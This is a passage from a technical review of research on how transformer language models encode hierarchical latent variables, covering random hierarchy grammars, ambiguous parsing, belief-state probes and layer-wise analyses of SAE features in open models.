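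### The staircase in autocorrelation

Cagnetta and Acevedo tested the persistence prediction separately by measuring autocorrelation backwards from position 31. In the ideal pattern, three completed variables summarise most of the recent context at that position: the level-1 variable for tokens 29–30, the level-2 variable for tokens 25–28 and the level-3 variable r₃ for tokens 17–24. Their codes should first appear at positions 30, 28 and 24, so the autocorrelation should fall after lags of 1, 3 and 7.

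Layers 3 and 4 follow this staircase. In layer 3, the autocorrelation falls by a factor of 8.5 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8. The corresponding factors in layer 4 are 7 and 13. At lags 4 to 7, r₃ alone accounts for 77–83% of the autocorrelation in layer 3, although its code accounts for only 2.6% of the variance at position 31. This supports the persistence prediction more directly than the shares of variance do, because it shows that the network encodes the variable in similar directions at different positions.

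The agreement is less complete at lags 1 to 3, where the three variables account for about a third to a half of the autocorrelation in both layers and the non-additive residual accounts for 30–44%. The level-4 variable for the first half should extend the staircase to lag 15, but its code is missing at position 31, so it contributes nothing.

The staircase also grows during training. Cagnetta and Acevedo examined layer 4 at four points, each on a plateau of the loss:

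| Training step | Largest blocks whose structure the model has learned | Autocorrelation in layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4 tokens | Only lag 1 stands out |
| 23,552 | 8 tokens | Lags 1 and 2 have their final values; lag 3 has a third of its final value |
| 93,184 | 16 tokens | Lags 4–7 appear, at 2–3.5 times their final values |
| 1,048,576 | 32 tokens | The staircase settles |

Each new step appears one stage after the loss shows that the model has learned the variable responsible for it. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest that the network starts to carry a variable across positions once it is learning the variable's parent. This fits the reasoning behind the persistence prediction, because a completed variable helps predict tokens outside its span only through its relationship with its siblings. They haven't yet confirmed this explanation by fitting the codes at the intermediate points.

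The layer that contains a variable can also change during training. When the model had learned blocks of 16 tokens, the correlations at lags 4 to 7 were in layer 2, but by the end of training they were in layer 3. Testing the layer prediction on a partly trained model could therefore give a different result from testing it on the finished one.

The training run confirms the predicted order, but not the amount of data predicted by the last-token formula for transformers. With v = 32 and m = 8, that formula gives 5.7 billion sentences for level 4, about 21 times the training set. The formula with weight sharing gives 11 million. Both formulas leave out constant factors, and the model saw each sentence four times, but the result suggests that ordinary next-token training needs less data than predicting only the last token, as Korchinski and colleagues found for masked tokens.

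### Where attention reflects the tree

A study of attention patterns seems to reach a different conclusion. Liu (2025, *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*) trained six-layer transformers on RHM data in which some levels had unequal rule probabilities. Liu scored each layer by how much its attention patterns varied with the tokens' relationships in the tree. The tests included new combinations of familiar rules and a harder transfer condition, which moved the unequal probabilities to different levels.

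In the left-to-right models, the first layer scored 0.24 on new combinations and 0.51 on transfer. In the masked models, the last layer scored highest on both, at 0.52 and 0.51. Liu concludes that left-to-right models concentrate compositional processing in the first layer and masked models in the last. The claim about left-to-right models oversimplifies Liu's own results, because their second layer scored 0.49 on new combinations, about twice the first layer's score.

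The attention scores don't contradict Cagnetta and Acevedo's map, because the scores measure where a layer gets information and the map shows what the resulting vector contains. To form the parent of a pair, the first layer has to bring in the previous token at even positions but not at odd ones. Its attention can therefore depend strongly on the tree even though it builds only level-1 variables. A later layer might attend less selectively and still produce a more abstract variable. Liu's stronger claim, that the first layer learns abstract compositional principles, would conflict with the map, but attention scores alone can't establish that claim.

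The masked results are harder to compare. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that attention in their masked models covered larger blocks of the tree from layer to layer, with no concentration in the last one. Liu's masked models had to predict the root as well as the missing tokens, which is another reason the last layer might combine information from the whole sentence. Both kinds of model in Liu's study also received worked examples in their input, so some attention may reflect how the models use those examples. Liu notes that the link between the scores and performance is only correlational. Fitting the joint regression to these models would show whether their high-scoring layers contain the abstract variables.

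## Transformers trained on ambiguous grammars and other known structures

Every sentence of an RHM has the same tree, so a network never has to work out which tokens belong together. In English, the grouping can be ambiguous. A reader may take "the complex houses" for a noun phrase and then find that "houses" is the verb. The layer, position and persistence predictions all assume that the network can tell where each span ends. Researchers have since trained networks on grammars whose trees vary, and on data with known hidden variables but no grammar.

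### Triples that arise by accident

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) defines a varying-tree RHM. Each symbol has m₂ rules with two children and m₃ rules with three, all drawn at random, and no two symbols share a pair or a triple. The paper sets m₂ = fv and m₃ = fv², so f is again the share of possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. Every branch still has L steps, so a sentence has between 2^L and 3^L tokens.

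Each rule is unambiguous on its own, but a legal pair can appear inside a legal triple. One of the paper's examples is the sentence efdef, from a grammar with L = 2. Five tokens can only split into a pair and a triple, and here both orders work because the grammar contains ef, def and efd. If their parents are X, Y and Z, then ef|def gives XY and efd|ef gives ZX. If only one of these were a legal pair, the level above would determine the split. In this grammar both are legal and they have different root symbols, so the sentence doesn't determine which split is correct.

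Such accidents are common. If p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of choosing a two-child or a three-child rule, a symbol produces a particular triple with probability p₃/m₃. The same three tokens appear by accident when a rule produces the first two and the next group starts with the third, with probability about p₂/(m₂v). Since m₂v and m₃ both equal fv², false triples are about as frequent as real ones wherever the grammar allows the overlapping pair, regardless of vocabulary size.

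Correlations still make the grammar learnable. Parley and colleagues analysed the task of predicting the root from labelled sentences, using an algorithm that measures how strongly each adjacent pair correlates with the label, averaged over positions. In a large vocabulary, true siblings stand out from pairs that straddle a boundary, and the algorithm clusters them by parent. For triples it first subtracts the correlation that comes from the pairs inside them. It then applies the rules it has found, which gives a list of candidate level-1 symbols, and repeats the procedure one level up. Some candidates are false, but their effect on the correlations vanishes as v grows. The algorithm needs about

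P = v m₃ m₂^(L−1) (2/p₂²)^(L−1)

labelled sentences. With f = 1/4 and L = 3 this grows as v⁵, and the learning curves of convolutional networks with different vocabularies collapsed onto one another after rescaling by that amount. Transformers followed the formula too, though the paper compares them only at low ambiguity, with f = 1/v. The proof covers the algorithm and not gradient descent, and Parley and colleagues leave the data requirements of next-token prediction open.

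### Inside-outside computation

A parser for a varying tree can't simply replace each group with its parent, because the grouping isn't known in advance. The inside-outside algorithm, which Zhao and colleagues' constructions implement, solves this in two passes.

The inside pass works upwards. For every span and every symbol z, it computes

M(span, z) = P(tokens in the span | z)

by trying each way to cut the span into two or three adjacent pieces, multiplying the probability of the matching rule by the M values of the pieces, and adding up the results. For efdef, it finds X over the first two tokens, Z over the first three, Y over the last three and X again over the last two. All four are candidates at this point.

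The outside pass works downwards from the root. It computes O(span, z), the probability of z standing in that place together with all the tokens outside the span. A child's value comes from its parent's O, the probability of the rule and the M values of its siblings, summed over all possible parents. Together the two passes give the probability that a candidate is genuine:

P(z generated the span | sentence) = O(span, z) × M(span, z) / P(sentence)

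A false candidate can have a large M, but its O is zero if no complete tree contains it. To predict a missing last token, the algorithm computes O for each possible token in the last position and rescales the values to sum to 1.

After e and f, a left-to-right model can't determine whether ef is a complete group or the start of efd. Theory therefore no longer guarantees that the model can identify a group with certainty at the end of its span, and the model may need some later tokens to do so. Until then, it can at best carry forward a probability for each candidate.

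### Variable trees in a trained transformer

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for this computation in transformers trained on a varying-tree RHM with L = 3, v = 8 and f = 1/4. Each symbol has two rules that produce two children and 16 that produce three. The trees have 1,872 possible shapes, but at this value of f nearly every complete sentence fits only one of them. Whole sentences start to become ambiguous at an f of about 3/8. The transformers had to predict only the last token of each sentence.

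One group of networks was trained on sentences of every shape, with both kinds of rule equally likely. A comparison group was trained only on sentences in which every symbol has three children. Parley tested both groups on all-ternary sentences, which have 27 tokens and are the hardest case because three-child rules are the most numerous.

The loss fell in stages, as it does for fixed trees. At four checkpoints, Parley trained linear probes to identify three hidden variables from the vector at the last token of each variable's span. The losses below follow from Parley's formulas for this grammar.

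| Stage | Lowest loss the stage allows (nats) | Variable that becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1.21 | None of the three |
| 1b | 0.69 | Level 1, tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | about 0.35 | Level 1, tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | about 0.26 | Level 2, tokens 1–9 |

Stage 1a exists only because of ambiguity, and networks trained on the fixed tree skip it. If the missing token completes a triple, the two tokens before it leave two candidates on average (vf = 2). If it completes a pair, there are about two more candidates. A network that can't tell these cases apart has an extra loss of (1 − f) log 2, or 0.52 nats. It can tell them apart once it recognises tokens 22–24 as a legal triple, because two legal triples in a row at the end of a sentence very rarely occur by chance.

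Both level-1 variables became readable before the level-2 variable, as predicted, but the one closer to the missing token did so at an earlier stage than the other. We would expect this from the theory of correlations when the last token is the only target. When a network learns a variable depends on the variable's distance from the target as well as its level.

### Where the layer prediction gives way

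For the fixed tree, Parley used a three-layer network and measured, after each layer, how well a linear readout of the final position predicts the missing token. The best prediction for stage k was available after layer k. This fits the ideal pattern described earlier, where a level-h variable forms at layer h and reaches later positions one layer afterwards. For example, the stage-3 prediction needs level-2 variables, so it should be ready after layer 3.

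In networks trained on varying trees, by contrast, the level-2 variable reached its full readability around the middle of the network, at about layer 3 of the six-layer model and about layer 6 of the 12-layer model. The readout of the missing token kept improving through the second half. The networks used more of these later layers in the final stage than in stage 2. Early in training, when they relied on the last few tokens, all the computation happened in a few layers at the bottom. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass, and notes that pretrained language models also tend to hold their most abstract information in the middle.

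The same variable in the same grammar therefore appeared at layer 3 in one network and layer 6 in another. The deeper network gained almost nothing from its extra layers, as the two training curves were practically identical. Its vectors were half as wide, which may have limited how much each layer could do. Even so, a variable's level alone can't predict the layer where it appears, because that layer also depends on the network's total depth and on how much disambiguation the data require.

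The evidence for total depth is better than the evidence for ambiguity. Parley's layer-by-layer comparison sets a three-layer network on fixed trees against six- and 12-layer networks on varying trees, so depth and ambiguity change together. Doshi and colleagues found that adding layers spreads the computation over more layers even when the tree is fixed. Ambiguity itself also seems to matter, because three layers were enough for the fixed tree but not for varying trees, where a three-layer network failed to reach the lowest loss even after about ten million steps, with wider vectors and a range of training settings. Parley conjectures that L + 1 layers are the minimum. The failed runs show that ordinary training had trouble finding suitable weights, but they can't show that no such weights exist.

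Testing on 27-token sentences raises another concern. A sentence reaches that length only if every rule has three children, and Parley padded shorter sentences on the left, so the absence of padding reveals the tree's shape. About one training sentence in 8,000 had this shape, or some 33,000 over the whole run, which may be enough for a network to learn the cue. The networks can't have used it at stage 1a, when they were still confusing pairs with triples. The readout of the missing token also followed roughly the same course across layers for sentences of other lengths. But the probes for hidden variables used only 27-token sentences, so they don't show whether the network detects that a span has ended when it could have ended elsewhere.

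No existing construction quite covers this case. Nandakumar and colleagues' construction allows several tree shapes, but each symbol must always have the same number of children, so the symbols reveal the shape.

### Longer sentences and fewer symbols

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already tested much longer ambiguous sentences, with a median length of 247 tokens in the hardest grammar. Their main grammars have six levels above the tokens, only three symbols at each level below the root, and rules with two or three children. With so few symbols, accidental groups are common. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors) to predict every next token, and the models' probabilities closely matched the grammar's.

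Their first probe predicted each token's ancestors from the last layer. It was linear in the activations but could combine those from all positions, including ones after the token. The table gives its accuracy on the hardest grammar during training, with levels numbered as in this report.

| Level | Untrained network | After 2,500 steps | After 25,000 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
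| 1 | 71.3% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 49.9% | 84.2% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 44.6% | 57.2% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 68.7% | 74.4% | 85.9% |

The untrained network does surprisingly well at the top levels, probably because position alone predicts the symbols well there. For example, three of the root's four rules start with the same symbol. Training improved level 1 before levels 4 and 5. After 2,500 steps, level 1 was almost perfect, while levels 4 and 5 were no better than in the untrained network.

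The lower levels also kept improving while the network learned the higher ones. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction, in which training the deeper layers helps correct features in the earlier ones. Ambiguity in the grammar is a further reason to expect this, because the wider context helps determine which low-level groups are real.

The position prediction was tested with a probe restricted to a single position, or to that position and its two neighbours. At the last token of a span, the probe recovered the span's symbol almost exactly. The models also encoded where spans end, which could be predicted with at least 98% accuracy at every level of the hardest grammar. An untrained network reached 99.4% at level 5, though, because so few tokens end a level-5 span. The level-2 comparison is more informative, with 98.3% for the trained model and 85.6% for the untrained one.

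DeBERTa, a model that fills in masked tokens, did not store high-level symbols at the ends of spans. Even with access to all positions, the probe recovered level-5 symbols from DeBERTa only 77.5% of the time, compared with 93.5% for a left-to-right model with similar attention. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually guess a masked token from its 20 or so nearest neighbours, without parsing the whole sentence.

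Layers followed the predicted order, with symbols nearer the root readable only in deeper layers. Allen-Zhu and Li don't claim that each level has its own layer, and a model with 12 layers for six levels could easily show the kind of stretching that Parley observed.

They also argue that the models run something like the inside pass. To merge two neighbouring spans into their parent, the position at the end of the second span has to read the position at the end of the first. After subtracting the general preference for nearby tokens, they found that attention favours such pairs of positions. This is suggestive, but attention that follows the tree is not necessary for the codes to form. A version whose attention was a fixed average over preceding tokens, regardless of their content, learned the hardest grammar better than the original GPT-2 design, and the probe recovered its level-5 symbols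 93.5% of the time. The feed-forward networks can therefore do much of the disambiguation.

### Probabilities in place of symbols

If a network has to track several candidates for a symbol, it doesn't have enough information to identify the true one. The probability of each candidate given the tokens so far is therefore a better target for a probe than the true symbol. Researchers have tested this idea on hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving at random between a few hidden states and emitting a token at each move. These models have no tree, but an observer still has to infer the current state from the tokens.

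The observer's belief is a list η of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After a token x, the belief becomes

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving to state j from state i. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

A belief can contain more information than a next-token prediction. Consider a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 knows only that the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only the observer who saw 01 can already be certain that the token after it will be 0.

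Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear regression from activations to beliefs. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. A two-dimensional projection of the final layer's 64-dimensional vectors closely reproduced this fractal. The match developed during training and held when the regression used only a fifth of the data. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of searching many dimensions for a particular shape. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks develop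 the same geometry.

The second process poses a problem for any prediction that assigns a variable to a layer. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer has to work out where the groups of three begin, much as a parser has to work out a varying tree, and can reach 36 different beliefs. Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs well from any single layer, but a regression on all the layers together succeeded. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. A regression on several layers has more inputs, so this is weaker evidence for a linear code than a readout from one layer. Still, a researcher who probed one layer at a time could have concluded that the network did not track these beliefs.

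Shai and colleagues attribute the difference to what the output requires. In the second process, several beliefs imply the same next-token probabilities, so the network can merge them before the last layer. In Mess3, the beliefs remain distinct in the final layer. Whether a code persists across layers is therefore separate from whether it persists across positions, though both depend on whether later computation still requires the variable. The code also doesn't have to be linear, since one researcher built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

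These processes have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses data closer to natural language. A teacher model wrote documents while a hidden variable, with eight states arranged in a ring, steered its output, and a student model trained on those documents. Researchers could then recover the ideal observer's beliefs linearly from the student's residual stream. The R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen all eight states equally often, but not the order in which they follow one another. Most of the readable belief therefore came from recognising the current state, and only the 0.08 difference is evidence that the student had learned how one state leads to the next. A model might instead rely on the last few tokens and track no belief at all, so *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry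 In-Context* (2026) uses predictors restricted to the most recent tokens as a baseline.

### Hierarchy without composition

In all the grammars above, a higher variable is made of lower ones, as a sentence is made of phrases. Hierarchies can also consist of classes within classes, as dogs are mammals and mammals are animals. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, built a dataset with only the second kind of hierarchy. They used percolation theory, the study of clusters that form when sites on a lattice fill at random. Their data points form clusters in a high-dimensional space. Each cluster divides in two, and so do its parts, until only single points remain. Every cluster and subcluster has its own latent variable, a random number, and a point's target value is the rescaled sum of the numbers for all the clusters that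 contain it.

Networks of three feed-forward blocks were trained to predict the target from a point's coordinates. On a single cluster of 200,000 points, the network explained 94% of the variance in the target, while a linear regression on the coordinates explained 51%. Linear probes recovered the latent variables from the activations with lower error than from the raw coordinates. But the error was nearly the same after every block, for both large and small clusters. Probes for partial sums, which would have detected a network adding up the variables from the top down, also showed no progression across blocks.

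The experiment could hardly have found one level per layer, because the network has three blocks and, by the paper's formula, an average point in that dataset belongs to about 560 nested clusters. The network also doesn't use attention or tokens, and its target is a sum in which no latent variable depends on another. Still, the result shows that a network can represent a deep hierarchy linearly without building it up layer by layer.

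Composition is a plausible explanation for the order across layers. A network that doesn't memorise long strings has to compute the children of an RHM symbol before the symbol itself. But a network can determine from the same input whether something is a dog and whether it is an animal, without needing one answer to get the other. On this view, nesting affects the order only when it requires one variable to be computed before another.

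A network trained on compositional data does not always form representations of the higher-level variables. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) describes networks that filled in masked tokens in data where small objects combine into larger ones. The networks formed representations of the larger objects only when the smaller ones did not contain enough information to infer the missing tokens.

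Comparing grammars with percolation clusters can't isolate the effect of composition, because the architecture, input and training task also differ. A modified RHM could isolate it by giving each symbol its own first child, which appears in all of that symbol's rules and in no other symbol's, while the remaining children vary. The tree would be as deep as before, but the first token in each span would be enough to identify the hidden symbol that generated the span. If composition produces the order in which levels become readable, then in a transformer trained on this grammar, all levels should be readable from the embeddings onwards, and at the start of each span instead of the end.

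## Evidence from models trained on real text

Nobody knows whether an ordinary paragraph has a tree of latent variables behind it, or what that tree would be. Linguists can label phrases and clauses, but those labels describe how people analyse a sentence, and a language model may divide text differently. Any test on real text therefore needs a proxy for the latent variables.

Cagnetta and Acevedo used the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A feature is active at a token if it appears in the sum.

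Using SAE features in place of the grammar's latent variables limits what can be tested. In the RHM, the grammar fixes the latent variables before training starts, so a network can fail to encode one. SAE features come from the network's activations, so the network encodes all of them by construction, and the layer prediction in its original form can't fail. Each layer also has its own dictionary, so a latent variable that several layers share may correspond to different features in each, or to several features at once. Nobody has a record of where a feature's span should end, either. Researchers can still test the weaker claim that features in deeper layers stay active over longer stretches of text.

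### Longer-lived features in deeper layers

The test covered five open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The text came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and The Pile, a mixture that includes web pages, books and code. Cagnetta and Acevedo defined a feature's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active. At each layer they measured persistence for the 1,000 features that were active on the most tokens, because rarer features had too few active stretches to average.

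Persistence rose with depth in every model, most steeply over the first half of the layers, and then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter. In Gemma 2 2B, average persistence grew from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8.

The average deep feature in Gemma 2 2B lasts about as long as a variable at the bottom of the tree in an RHM with s = 2. In the ideal pattern for that RHM, a level-1 variable that comes first in its pair is useful for two positions, and a level-3 variable for eight. Any long-lived variables in Gemma must be in the tail of the distribution of lifetimes, which reaches tens of tokens in the deeper layers, although fewer than 1% of features at any layer average more than 25 tokens.

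SAEs make features look slightly more short-lived than they are. They set weak features to zero, so a feature near the threshold can vanish for one token and return at the next. Bridging these one-token gaps raised a layer's average persistence by 10–44%, but didn't change how the layers ranked by persistence.

The autocorrelation of the activations, which measures how similar a layer's vectors are at two positions a given distance apart, also grew with depth. In the shallowest layers it faded within a few tokens, while in the deepest it levelled off and stayed flat for the length of the text. For each layer, Cagnetta and Acevedo summed the autocorrelation over all distances and compared the sum with the layer's average persistence. Across a model's layers, the two correlated at 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the model and corpus. Any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across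 layers, so this is weaker evidence than the size of the correlation suggests. The comparison also used only every second layer, which leaves about six points for Pythia-160M.

### Topic, frequency and word order

An article about football mentions football throughout, so a feature for football would be active often, sometimes on neighbouring tokens by chance. It would also make distant activations resemble each other. Both effects could occur without the model tracking anything that has a beginning and an end.

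To separate this effect from persistence, Cagnetta and Acevedo split each activation φ_t into the mean m over the whole text and a remainder δ_t. If we randomly reorder the activations of a text with T tokens, the expected product of any two of them is

‖m‖² − (average of ‖δ_t‖²)/(T − 1)

whatever the distance between them. For texts of this length the second term is negligible, so the autocorrelation that survives shuffling is ‖m‖², which comes from content that the whole text shares.

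As the formula implies, shuffling the tokens within each text from The Pile made the autocorrelation flat in Gemma 2 2B, and its height still grew with depth. Most of the growth in persistence disappeared. Average persistence stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens at every layer, so how often features are active in a text can explain at most about 0.2 of the original 0.7-token rise. Frequency across the whole corpus explains even less. A feature that is active on a random fraction f of tokens has runs of 1/(1 − f) tokens on average. The selected features were active on 3–7% of tokens, which gives runs of only 1.03 to 1.08 tokens, with no growth across layers.

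Subtracting m from every activation removes the flat tail. With m subtracted, the summed autocorrelation rose through the first half of the network and roughly levelled off in the second, so the raw sum's steady climb through the later layers comes from content shared by the whole text. In most models, the corrected sum tracked persistence more closely than the raw sum did, but in Gemma 2 9B it tracked persistence less closely.

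A topic is a latent variable, and knowing it helps a model predict every later sentence, so shared content is not necessarily an artefact. But a topic doesn't fit well into an RHM tree, because it seems to influence each sentence more directly than the tree allows. In the tree, a high-level variable affects distant tokens only through its children, and once a model knows a child, the parent adds no information about that child's tokens.

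The rest of the persistence clearly depends on word order, but the persistent content need not be abstract. A feature for text inside a web address or a block of code would also count as long-lived, because it would stay active for many tokens. Attention could also produce some of the autocorrelation, as it did in the untrained RHM transformer. If attention gives more weight to recent tokens, the similarity between positions will fall with distance even if the model has no lasting latent variable. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove this effect, but measuring untrained copies of the same models would show part of it.

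In the RHM, the sharp drops in autocorrelation at the ends of spans were evidence against such explanations. In real text, spans vary in length, and the reference token is the last one in a text cut to a fixed length, so it can fall anywhere in a sentence. Averaging over 500 texts would therefore smooth out any sharp drops. The smooth curves are consistent with a tree of latent variables, but we would also expect them from many kinds of slowly changing content.

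### Removing persistent features

Cagnetta and Acevedo also measured how much of the autocorrelation individual features account for. In the deepest layer with an available SAE, they took the 500 longest episodes of the 400 most persistent features, with at most two episodes per feature. They removed the feature's direction w from every activation in the episode except the last and measured how much the average similarity to the last activation fell. The table gives the percentage decrease, first for The Pile, then for WikiText.

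| Model | One persistent feature | Non-persistent control feature | All active features | One persistent feature, measured against the token after the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9, 3.2 | 0.0, 0.0 | 59, 68 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2, 3.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 53, 53 | 1.2, 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2, 13.3 | 0.7, 0.7 | 44, 60 | 8.4, 8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4, 4.2 | 0.1, 0.0 | 68, 64 | 2.1, 1.8 |
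| Qwen3-8B | 6.8, 7.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 66, 68 | 4.2, 3.8 |

The contrast with the control looks decisive, but simple arithmetic makes much of it inevitable. Removing w from an activation φ_t changes its product with the last activation φ_e by exactly

−(φ_t · w)(φ_e · w)/‖w‖²

A persistent feature is active at both positions, so both products are normally positive and the similarity has to fall. The control feature was active at the start of the episode but didn't last, so at most positions at least one of the products is small. The control features also tend to be weaker. In Gemma 2 9B they accounted for a median of 0.29% of the activation's squared length where they were active, compared with 1.2% for the persistent features. This difference in strength can't explain the result, since four times the control's effect would still be close to zero.

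The size of the effect is more informative than its direction. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, a feature with about 1.2% of the squared length accounts for 3.0% of the autocorrelation, so persistent features contribute more than their share. However, the features measured are among the most persistent in the layer. Removing every active feature still leaves from a third to more than half of the autocorrelation, partly because the SAEs don't capture the whole activation.

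If an episode matched the span of a latent variable, the feature's direction should matter much less one token after the episode ends. It does in Gemma 2 2B, but in Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B more than half of the effect remains, and it is still present three tokens later. Either the variable persists after the feature's activation falls below the SAE's threshold, or the same direction also carries other content that lasts longer. Under either explanation, the end of an episode doesn't reliably mark the end of a span.

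The measurement also covers only the activations, so it shows where the autocorrelation comes from but not whether the model's predictions depend on the persistent features.

### Where abstract content sits

In models that predict the next token, abstraction that peaks in the middle layers would fit the theory better than abstraction that keeps increasing up to the output, which the theory doesn't predict. In the small transformer trained on the RHM, the last layer mostly encoded upcoming tokens, and in Parley's networks the highest-level variable that the probes tested was most readable near the middle.

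In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found such a peak in Anthropic's Claude models using the Jacobian lens, a readout that doesn't require an SAE. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would alter the final layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they applied this average effect to it, followed by the model's usual output step. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

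They then measured how often nearby positions had the same word at the top of the list. In the first third of the layers, this happened hardly more often than in a baseline with shuffled positions. It became much more common across a broad band of middle layers, then fell back towards the baseline in the last few layers, where the lens mostly showed the next token.

The shuffled baseline should discount words that are prominent throughout a text, so this curve is best compared with Cagnetta and Acevedo's mean-subtracted profile. Both rise in the first half of the network, but their profile then levels off, while this curve eventually falls. The lens probably causes this difference, because it captures less than a tenth of the activation's variance and its top word near the output has to change with almost every token, even if the rest of the vector contains content that changes more slowly.

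Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens could also be missing content in the early layers. To check, they gave a model sentences in which one word's embedding was a blend of two country names, and they varied the blend. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at a threshold. This measurement didn't use the lens, so the model's processing does seem to change at that depth.

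DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, has a similar middle region. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared its vectors for about 2,000 short sentences with those for their paraphrases. Their similarity score is 1 if each sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both sets, and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. Similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer.

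Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings scored above 0.7 at every layer. The curve is flat, with neither a climb nor a peak. This is compatible with the layer prediction, which concerns when a variable first becomes readable, but it gives no sign that the model discards grammatical detail as it builds up meaning. Part of the reason may be that the comparison placed the vectors of the last six tokens side by side, so each token could keep its own part of speech.

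Acevedo and colleagues also tracked Pythia-6.9B through training. Very early in training, the average vector for a grammatical pattern accounted for up to about half of a sentence vector's squared length. The share due to meaning grew later. This resembles the learning order that the random hierarchy model predicts, although grammar and meaning aren't two levels of one tree.

### One climb and two peaks

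The clearest climb through the layers comes from *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025), which varied how many words a model had to combine. Bogdan gave very short texts to Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and fitted linear classifiers and regressions to each layer's activations. One classifier predicted properties of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, and another predicted whether two objects are related, such as a church and an organ. A third separated valid analogies from invalid ones. In the hardest version, the second pair was reversed, so "a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" became "a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both pairs are still related, so a model can detect the error only by comparing them.

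Single objects were most readable in layers 2–7, pairs in layers 8–12 and analogies in layers 10–15. This matches the predicted order from short spans to long ones, but each level covers several layers instead of one. Bogdan describes the shift from pairs to analogies as more subtle than the shift from objects to pairs. The datasets were small, with only 60 word pairs and 50 analogies.

Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, doesn't follow this pattern. The readability of both pairs and analogies peaked around layers 12–16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25–33. The two peaks were clearest in the vectors that the attention and feed-forward steps add to the residual stream, so the layers between the peaks may add less of this information without removing what is already there. The second peak also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters, so size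 alone doesn't explain it.

In another experiment, Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and tried to recover the opening relation from the last word. This worked best around layer 35, close to the second peak. Bogdan speculates that the model first analyses a short fragment, then uses the wider context to update that analysis. This would resemble the inside and outside passes of a parser.

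The filler experiment also seems to contradict the persistence prediction, since a relation between two words remained readable long after the sentence about them had ended. But the filler was the same nearly every time, so almost all of the variation at the last word came from the opening sentence. A classifier could therefore succeed even if only a very faint trace of the relation remained.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, found that multiple peaks are common in smaller models too. Henry followed seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, through 35 models. At each layer, Henry measured the distance between the average activations for two contrasting groups of texts, divided by the spread within the groups. The average concept had 2.2 separate regions of depth, each with its own peak, though this number depends on the detector, which accepts peaks as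 small as 0.5% of the maximum. The directions that separated the groups at a shallow peak and a deep peak had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. The label "negation" may therefore refer to one variable in the early layers and a different one in later layers.

The concepts had no reliable order across models either. Across 29 models, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the consensus was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation rose to 0.43 when Henry located each concept at its tallest peak instead of the peak with the highest combined score. Henry could not reproduce the consistent order reported in an earlier version of the paper. When a concept has several peaks, the question of which layer contains it may have no stable answer.

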